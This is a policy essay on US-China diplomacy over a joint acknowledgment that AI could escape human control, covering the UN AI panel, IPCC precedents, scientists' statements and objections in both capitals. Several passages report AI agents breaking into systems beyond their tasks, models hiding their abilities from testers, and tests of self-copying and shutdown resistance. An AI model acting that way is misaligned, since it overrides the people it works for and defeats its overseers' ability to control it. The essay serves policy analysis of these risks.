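In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI. They set its rules in an August 2025 General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel assesses existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary a year, with shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It is not allowed to cover military AI. It also reports to governments on its work up to twice a year and hears their views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, but governments can't amend what it writes.

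The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel without a vote. The Trump administration could have demanded a vote and opposed it. At the same meeting, according to the UN, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

Six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with it, and two countries abstained. The Secretary-General had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer quoted the delegate as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian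 governments might influence, and reported a complaint that the selection had not been transparent.

China almost certainly voted in favour, since it neither voted against nor abstained, though the UN's summary does not list the yes votes. In a joint statement, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's delegate asked the panel to treat help for poorer countries, the subject of China's 2024 UN resolution, as a "core issue".

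Two of the 40 members are American (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer) and two are Chinese (Haitao Song and Jian Wang). All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, supported the secretariat's work on the first report. The United States and China are not among the donors.

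#### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Most of the report concerns jobs, languages, children, disinformation and unequal access to computing power. In the executive summary, the panel also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and says that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking".

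The panel went further in the main text, writing that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy. It said current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk because a model may hide its abilities or intentions from the people testing it. The panel also described a feedback loop in which developers use AI to write most of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make control even harder.

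The executive summary does very well on the four questions. It is one text, refers to the systems' own behaviour, covers far more than weapons and uses the word "catastrophic". But the disclaimer at the front states that the report should not be read as the official view of any state, and describes a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. The two Chinese and two American members could therefore disagree with the passage on control and still be named in the report.

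The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, including Chinese, but the full report only in English and French. Negotiators would therefore have matching English and Chinese wording for the sentences quoted from the summary, but would have to translate the longer passage on agents.

#### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September, three days before Trump received Xi at the White House, the panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the Hugging Face intrusion. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Bengio, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

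The brief's definition of loss of control covers any autonomous AI system that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop". The word "reliably" makes this definition much easier to meet than the one in the earlier *International AI Safety Report*. If the hospital's technicians could stop the billing agent on some days but not on others, they would have lost control of it by the brief's definition but not by the earlier report's. Two governments that cited "loss of control" from different reports might therefore mean quite different events.

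The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure at one company can spread across borders. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that the panel had turned a company's failure of oversight into a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. It also criticised the panel as opaque. Its objection to the panel's emphasis is reasonable, since OpenAI had switched off safeguards and ignored an earlier warning. But the panel did write that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. The two accounts can both be true, and the company's carelessness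 does not explain why the agents knowingly went outside their tasks.

Chinese state media covered the panel respectfully. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". In September, Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported the finding that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, but left out the definition of loss of control. These are English-language articles for foreign readers, and quoting a UN official or scientist does not commit Beijing to anything. Still, a Chinese diplomat who wanted to quote the panel could point to state media as a precedent.

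### What line-by-line approval gains and costs

Unlike the UN panel's report, the IPCC's summaries have no disclaimer keeping governments out. An IPCC assessment consists of long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, then meet the authors for a week or more to agree on each sentence of the summary by consensus, so a single delegation can delay a sentence. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the chapters, but they can't make governments keep a sentence.

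Governments can remove much of a scientific summary before approving it, as they did at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The chapter on international cooperation had two coordinating authors, the American economist Robert Stavins of Harvard and the Chinese economist Zou Ji. Stavins complained afterwards in an open letter that governments had cut nearly three quarters of the matching part of the summary before agreeing to it. They cut some sentences and examples because one or two countries disliked them. He blamed a conflict of interest more than bad faith, because many delegates were also negotiating the next climate treaty and did not want the summary to weaken their position.

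At the same meeting, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts would have drawn attention to the rapid growth of emissions in middle-income countries, of which China was the largest. The material remained in the chapters, which far fewer officials read.

Government approval sometimes only softens a sentence. In Madrid in 1995, the draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the conclusion, and after a long argument delegates settled on "discernible", a weaker word meaning only that the influence can be detected. The compromise was probably worthwhile, because the oil exporters had then accepted that humans were changing the climate, in a document that other governments could quote to them for years.

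Even full approval of an assessment does not oblige a government to agree with it later. In October 2018, during Trump's first term, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The State Department said that American acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion".

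Delegates could easily do the same to the UN panel's sentence that reliable methods of retaining control "are lacking". An American delegate might prefer "are under development", since the original suggests that American companies are selling something they can't control. A Chinese delegate might accept the original but ask for a mention of misuse beside it. They might agree on "methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems need further improvement". Both governments would then have admitted that today's methods are inadequate, which would still be worth having, but few readers would infer that anyone was in danger.

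Government approval also takes time. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and governments approve the summary only at the end. The UN's AI panel published its brief about ten weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. If 193 governments had needed to approve each sentence, the agents involved would have been obsolete before the text appeared. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who formerly represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the underlying conflict between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible. The AI panel has so far put credibility first, so no government is accountable for the contents of its report.

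Approval would be quicker with only two governments, and they would need to approve only a page. But the current American administration shows little interest in the procedure. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

### Statements by scientists

Scientists can also issue statements without government approval. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings mainly of Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. The participants usually publish a short statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

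The Venice statement, which scientists issued in September 2024, is the closest thing to a finished draft of a joint acknowledgment. It warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of advanced AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". This one text separates loss of control from misuse, applies to civilian systems and makes the severity clear. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The scientists' fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt specifically with keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control.

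These statements have no government standing. The participants choose themselves, and people who don't think loss of control is a serious risk have little reason to attend. The statements show that leading Chinese and American scientists can agree on wording in both languages, but not that a typical scientist in either country would accept it, let alone a foreign ministry.

The Singapore Consensus is closer to government, because Singapore's authorities convene the meetings behind it. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), listed assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects needing research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge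 to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control.

The contributors are an unusually broad group, and all of them spoke for themselves rather than their employers. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others are researchers from Fudan University and Palisade Research, groups that have tested whether models copy themselves or resist shutdown. Two contributors work for CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, and others work for the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, but none works for the US government.

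Casper and Mindermann describe the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". This limited scope makes it easier to sign, because agreeing that a problem needs research is a much smaller step than agreeing that it could be catastrophic. They also argue that sharing such research puts competitors at little or no disadvantage. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on American and Chinese rules among others. One is "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is running, which is far less ambiguous than "human control".

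Many of the same people are involved in all these efforts. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sat on the Singapore steering committee and signed the Venice statement. At least three other members of the UN panel also contributed to the 2026 safety report, and the panel's preliminary report cites it repeatedly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the safety report, the panel and the Singapore Consensus. A negotiator should not count these as separate confirmations that the danger is real. An official who wanted to reject them could call them one group of scientists citing itself. That would be unfair to the sceptics involved, but not absurd.

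### Which assessment both governments could cite

| Assessment | Governments' part in the wording | Washington's position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Nominees commented, writers decided | Backed it, through a nominee from Biden's time | Backed it |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Nominees commented, writers decided | Declined to back it | Backed it |
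| UN panel's report and brief, July and September 2026 | None | Accepted the panel's creation, then voted against its members | Supports the panel |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | None | None taken | None taken |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | None by either government | None taken | None taken |

China could cite almost any of these assessments without embarrassment, so the choice depends mainly on what the United States would accept. The United States objects to the UN panel as an institution. In February, months before the panel had published anything, the US delegate complained about sovereignty, the UN's mandate and how members were selected. Because the administration considers the panel an overreach, it is unlikely to quote it in a text with China, however good the science is.

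The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is the only assessment of loss of control that both governments have backed. It could supply a definition of the risk and a fair account of how far experts disagree about it. It is a poor source on current AI systems, because its judgment that AI lacked the abilities needed for loss of control concerned models that developers have since replaced. Trump administration officials could also disown it as the Biden administration's work.

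Washington could return to the *International AI Safety Report* more easily than it could use the UN panel. The administration would only have to nominate an expert for the report's next edition, whereas using the panel would mean reversing a recorded vote and softening its general opposition to UN involvement in AI. The panel is due to present its next annual report to governments in New York in May 2027, even if the US position has not changed, and the United States will then have to decide whether to dispute the findings or only the panel's right to make them.

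## Objections in Washington

Some American critics would object to any official statement that AI might escape human control. Others would object to a joint statement with Beijing but might accept one that Trump made alone. Most of the published objections from Washington's think tanks are about China, while the president's own objections are mostly to the claim that AI might escape control.

### Fear of regulation

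At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports a narrower objection to "globalist regulation", which would leave room for American rules. Both articles report that he also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

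Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued in general terms in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (quoted in IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

Acknowledging a risk restricts nobody by itself, so the objection depends on what follows. Critics' best example is the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding set no limits on emissions, but the Clean Air Act then required the agency to regulate emissions from new cars, and rules for power plants followed. The Trump administration moved to rescind the finding in 2025. Officials who have worked that hard to undo one official statement about a risk have reason to be wary of signing another.

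But the 2009 finding had this effect because Congress had already passed a law that required action after such a finding. No federal law requires action after a finding that AI might escape control. A state legislator could quote a joint statement in support of a new bill, though California included AI evading control in SB 53 without one.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about diplomacy than about domestic law. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, argues that talks can drift into binding limits that only the honest side observes. The paper cites two precedents. The 1922 naval treaty capped battleship tonnage, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the other signatories had planned their fleets around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 convention against biological weapons while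 secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be harder to police than either because it has no equivalent of tonnage to count.

These are good arguments against a treaty that caps AI development, but they do not apply to a joint acknowledgment. R Street more or less concedes this. In the full title of its article, it tells Washington not to sign anything, but in the text it lists identifying "shared concerns about AI development" among the goals that would not constrain American companies.

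### Doubts about the danger and about who benefits

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has made the most pointed case that the fear is exaggerated. In August 2025 he wrote that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, when the leading models were performing at similar levels. Two months later he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was encouraging rules it could afford and smaller rivals couldn't. If Sacks is right, a presidential statement about losing control would give a few companies free publicity, endorsed by both Washington and Beijing.

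People who favour talks have also noticed that the companies' position is odd. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders keep describing doomsday while racing to build and sell the technology.

However, the same suspicion applies to warnings about a race with China. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of such a race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Companies can profit from fear of AI and from fear of China, so their motives are a poor guide to whether either fear is justified.

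Evidence that the companies would rather not have produced is a better guide. OpenAI had to apologise to Australia for what its agent did, which makes little sense as advertising. The bunching that Sacks described is also irrelevant, since an agent can break into another company's computers whether or not its developer is far ahead. Regulatory capture requires regulation, and a statement that creates no licence or test gives large companies no advantage over small ones.

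The rest of the objection is a disagreement about probability. An official who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably refuse to sign a statement that implies otherwise, but has less reason to refuse one that gives no probability.

### Lawsuits and public alarm

Few officials openly object that acknowledging the risk would help people suing AI companies, but government lawyers would surely raise this objection. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A lawyer whose client had been harmed by a runaway AI agent would want to show the jury a statement in which the president acknowledged that this could happen.

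A joint acknowledgment might also hurt sales of American technology. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked Congress to drop a bill on tracking advanced chips. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the council and its allies wrote that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology was harmful. Foreign customers would presumably be even more concerned if Washington suggested that nobody might be able to control the technology.

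On the legal objection, plaintiffs already have better evidence against the companies than a joint statement would provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of models entering systems without permission, and a lawyer trying to prove what the companies could foresee would start with those accounts. Courts generally allow a party's own statements to be used against it, but might well treat a diplomatic communiqué as hearsay. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, but foreign governments already learned of the Australian breach from OpenAI and the press, and customers would at least learn from a joint statement that the danger is not limited to American products.

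Polls suggest that the public can become alarmed without an official statement. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In the September 2026 poll, half of respondents feared extinction, and ABC News reported that public concern about a catastrophe had been growing even before that month's summit.

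Americans have also told pollsters they would accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Republicans were nearly as likely as the public overall to choose the rules. But about four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so politicians on either side can cite the survey.

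None of these surveys included a question about a joint statement with China. They show that many voters would agree with a president who acknowledged the risk, but not whether those voters would want him to do so jointly with Xi.

### Whether Beijing would keep its word

Distrust of Beijing is the most common objection to a joint text, and those who raise it often accept that AI is dangerous. Before the September summit, Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised officials to doubt that guardrails nobody could enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) wanted to judge the summit by whether China kept its earlier promises, and he saw growing evidence that it wasn't keeping them. For instance, China had promised in May to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases had only recently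 picked up.

Harding gives the background to this distrust in his earlier paper, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). He lists industrial espionage, stolen intellectual property, chip smuggling and the seizure of islands, and finds it ironic that Beijing asks both sides to honour their words. He does not deny in either paper that AI could escape human control, so Heritage's objection, as far as these papers show, is to relying on China.

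Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, reaches a similar conclusion. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing is very unlikely to accept limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up, that nobody could verify such limits, and that China would probably break them. He calls the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are likely a "class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. He also notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have never been through such a crisis.

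Another worry is that an agreement could make American officials less willing to recognize or reveal its failures. In "No to an AI armistice with China" in the *Washington Examiner*, Sean Durns argues that American policymakers became so invested in arms control with the Soviet Union that they overlooked poor results, and that elected officials who had backed an agreement were reluctant to reveal its failures.

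#### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

Both sides of this argument can cite the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi announced at the White House on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the aim of giving its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

Xi agreed under pressure. In 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In April 2015, Obama created a power to impose sanctions for theft by hacking, and that August newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it.

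Early evidence was mixed. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government kept targeting American technology and pharmaceutical companies within days of the announcement. In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the public exposure of Chinese hackers.

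The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing commercial secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials described the campaign as a breach of the agreement, which Beijing denied. Analysts still disagree about whether China ever reduced its theft much or mainly moved the work from soldiers to quieter and more skilful intelligence officers. The agreement's wording made the question hard to settle, because a violation depended on why the hackers took the secrets as well as whether they did.

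This record makes me fairly doubtful that Beijing would keep a promise about AI once outside pressure eased. It does less to weaken the case for an acknowledgment, because a statement that a danger exists can't be broken the way a promise not to steal can, though a government could still act as if it had never made the statement. A critic may answer that such a statement is therefore worthless. Whether that is right depends on whether a government can change what the other side expects by making a statement that requires it to give up nothing.

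The 2015 text was also somewhat useful after China apparently broke it. When Britain and other allies joined the American criticism in December 2018, they could accuse Beijing of violating its own commitment rather than a standard Washington had invented. Similarly, if a Chinese company later hid the escape of one of its models, a joint acknowledgment would make it harder for Beijing to argue that nobody had considered the danger serious.

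Supporters of talks also question whether cooperation requires trust. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that Washington and Moscow, though adversaries, worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both thought the consequences would be devastating. A joint acknowledgment would record roughly the same kind of agreement about the consequences of losing control of AI.

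### Chips as the price

McGuire's most concrete charge is that Beijing wants AI talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is the Geneva talks of 2024, where the Chinese delegation pressed its complaints about chip controls. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. If he is right, every month of relief from the controls would be valuable to Beijing, and it would give up very little by offering a sentence about human control in return.

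This objection is partly about Trump. Roll Call reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said on 23 September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, and she wanted Nvidia's chief executive kept well away from the talks. The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

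Events in May gave the critics some grounds for suspicion. Shortly after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten major buyers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*. The two governments had just agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that they were a matter for the Commerce Department (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). No published evidence connects the approvals to the agreement on dialogue, and the H200 is an older chip that brought Nvidia less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from China in the second quarter.

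By November the administration was moving the other way. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, it acted to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Asked about the existing curbs, Bessent said, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). The dialogue on AI continued, so Beijing has not so far made relief on chips a condition for talking.

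The best answer to the objection is for the United States to refuse concessions on chips but still acknowledge the risk jointly with China. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would reject any "chips for safety" deal but wants both governments to talk and agree that the most extreme risks are real. Singer thinks this has become possible because Chinese laboratories now test for such risks themselves. McGuire, though pessimistic, also supports a dialogue if it covers only safety and Washington tightens its export controls at the same time.

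Thorbecke would also keep the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, which is difficult while trade negotiators run them. R Street thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety, and that finance ministries may make binding commitments simply because summits are expected to produce results. Moving the subject to technical officials would address both concerns better than avoiding it.

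### Helping a rival

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News. To someone who sees AI as a contest, even talks that seem harmless may help China. One fear is that American experts would teach China to build more reliable systems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes this fear seriously but finds less risk in discussing subjects that are not technical, such as defining red lines. It adds that discussing some of these subjects could still have a "seatbelt-and-brakes" effect, in which safer technology lets its owner go faster. Ding Xuexiang used a similar image at Davos to argue for safety. An acknowledgment that described a danger without explaining how to prevent it would teach Chinese engineers almost nothing.

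Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks the United States has more to lose by staying out of talks with China. In remarks reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she called talks a form of "self-preservation" because they show Washington where China is going, how it is getting there and where it has failed. She also asked how the United States could exploit China's vulnerabilities if it had cut itself off from learning about them.

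The other fear is that Beijing would gain prestige. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a Chinese diplomatic campaign on AI governance. If Trump endorsed Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control, Beijing could tell other countries that Washington had accepted the Chinese position. American negotiators could reduce that risk by proposing their own wording, drawn from Trump's AI Action Plan or his accord with the companies. Bessent said in May that the talks would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then spread them to the world. He also doubted that the talks would happen if China were ahead, which is an argument for settling the wording while America still leads.

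Some legislators want much more than a one-sentence acknowledgment. On 23 September, the day Schumer complained about chips, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. In their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for standards on testing, human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verification. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). That request may have confirmed R Street's fear that talks lead to limits.

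All 17 were Democrats, which limits their influence on Trump. Josh Hawley, a Republican, has put loss of control into a bill, but the bill concerns American developers and would require nothing of Beijing. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) tries an argument better suited to Trump, that a president who had promised to be a peacemaker could make an AI deal with China part of his legacy.

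## Objections in Beijing

Chinese opponents of a joint acknowledgment are harder to find in print than American ones. Ministries in Beijing don't publish their disagreements, and legislators don't write open letters to Xi. The objections appear mostly in spokespeople's complaints about American policy, in state media, and in essays by scholars who favour talks but attach conditions.

### A freeze that favours the leader

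Many Chinese commentators suspect that Washington brings up the dangers of AI to hold China back. When news of the planned AI talks broke in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing the lead, according to Asia Times. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing. The commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls despite the talks.

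The suspicion has some logic, since a country whose lead is shrinking has the most to gain from a freeze. It also has a precedent in 1963, when Beijing called the treaty banning most nuclear tests a fraud. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated that treaty after testing their own bombs. China tested its first bomb the next year and did not sign a complete test ban until 1996, when it had an arsenal.

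The commentators have drawn on statements by American companies and officials. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a report arguing that advanced chips remained essential for training frontier models. The company warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American ones. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) includes a picture of the report, with a caption describing it as a call to slow China's AI development. Anthropic also warns about losing control of AI, so an official in Beijing could easily conclude that the warnings and the lobbying serve the same purpose. The Fudan paper also quotes Bessent's explanation that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

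In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's centre on AI governance, supports exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents. But she writes that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". That is a reasonable objection to an American test that Chinese models would have to pass, but it has much less force against a statement that both governments draft.

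Trump's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a plan to contain China through fear of AI. *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) observed that American policy had already moved from governing risk to accelerating innovation. Trump has also called the danger a hoax, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to frighten China into slowing down.

### Chips and the trade negotiators

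Chinese officials complain far more about export controls than about anything Americans say on AI risk, and the same trade negotiators now handle both subjects. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this overlap to the frequent and fairly stable channel the two teams had after several rounds of trade talks. The researchers therefore expected the AI talks to "lean toward trade related issues", with export controls near the centre.

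They also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two sides were considering three AI risks for the talks: unexpected failure or loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons that behave uncontrollably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models. After the summit, Bessent spoke mainly about keeping models from such groups. On that evidence, it was the American side that publicly narrowed the subject to misuse.

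When the talks took place in New York in September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade.

A later analysis from Fudan University called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. The United States did badly by that standard in the autumn. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry responded by asking Washington to revoke its restrictions and "make good use of" the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). On 12 November a China Daily editorial said Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports.

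Four days later the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Chinese companies had been training models on advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule requires a licence to ship such chips to companies in those countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Russian news agency Sputnik reported that overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to China-based companies had 90 days to get an American licence, and that officials would decide case by case.

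China's foreign ministry called the US rule on remote access to advanced chips economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule's title probably made the reaction worse, because it uses "super intelligence", the name Washington wants Beijing to accept for their dialogue, in a measure against Chinese companies.

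Yet Xi met Trump two days after these protests and again proposed that they keep AI under human control. In Xinhua's account, he asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns but did not mention chips. So far, Beijing has raised the chip controls as a grievance alongside the AI talks.

China has twice before accepted language on AI without getting any relief on chips. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023. At Lima, with the controls still in force, Xi accepted the sentence on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Washington tightened the controls again about two weeks later, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not withdraw its agreement to the sentence.

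Beijing might also refuse chips as part of a deal. In May, Washington reportedly cleared sales of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips to each buyer. The terms give the US government a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Fudan's researchers thought China was unlikely to accept this kind of "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina that Beijing had itself delayed earlier purchases, and that its "security hawks" feared dependence on American technology while "development boosters" wanted the computing power. If Trump offered chips in exchange for a statement about losing control of AI, the hawks might object more to the chips than to the statement.

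Some Chinese writers would separate AI safety from competition. Zhang Rui, an economics professor writing for the financial news outlet Yicai, distinguishes between technological competition, national security and global risk. He would let both countries keep strict limits on advanced chip design and military AI while they cooperate on safety. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

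### Development first, and at the United Nations

A Chinese diplomat could also object that a text between two rich AI powers leaves out the countries that have little advanced AI of their own. China presents itself as their advocate, and its UN resolution was about giving them access to the technology. Zhang writes that most countries care less about choosing between American and Chinese AI than about getting it at a reasonable cost, protecting their data, training people and having a say in the rules. He wants the two powers to cooperate more within the UN and other international bodies. Cai likewise insists that AI governance must not become a closed club.

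In an October commentary, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, criticises the American and European AI safety community as elite and centred on the West, with very few Chinese members and little discussion of developing countries. It argues that other countries would be reluctant to accept rules written mainly by Americans.

This complaint is partly fair. But the scientists' statements on loss of control have Chinese signatories, and the UN panel that warned about it has members from many developing countries. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while China did not.

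Beijing also worries about how a joint text would look. Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi the "G2", a term for joint leadership of the world that Chinese leaders have rejected since at least 2009. A joint text on a danger to all humanity might look like that kind of leadership. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart over the summer's international meetings, so China may also be reluctant to let a bilateral text compete with the forums it has been building.

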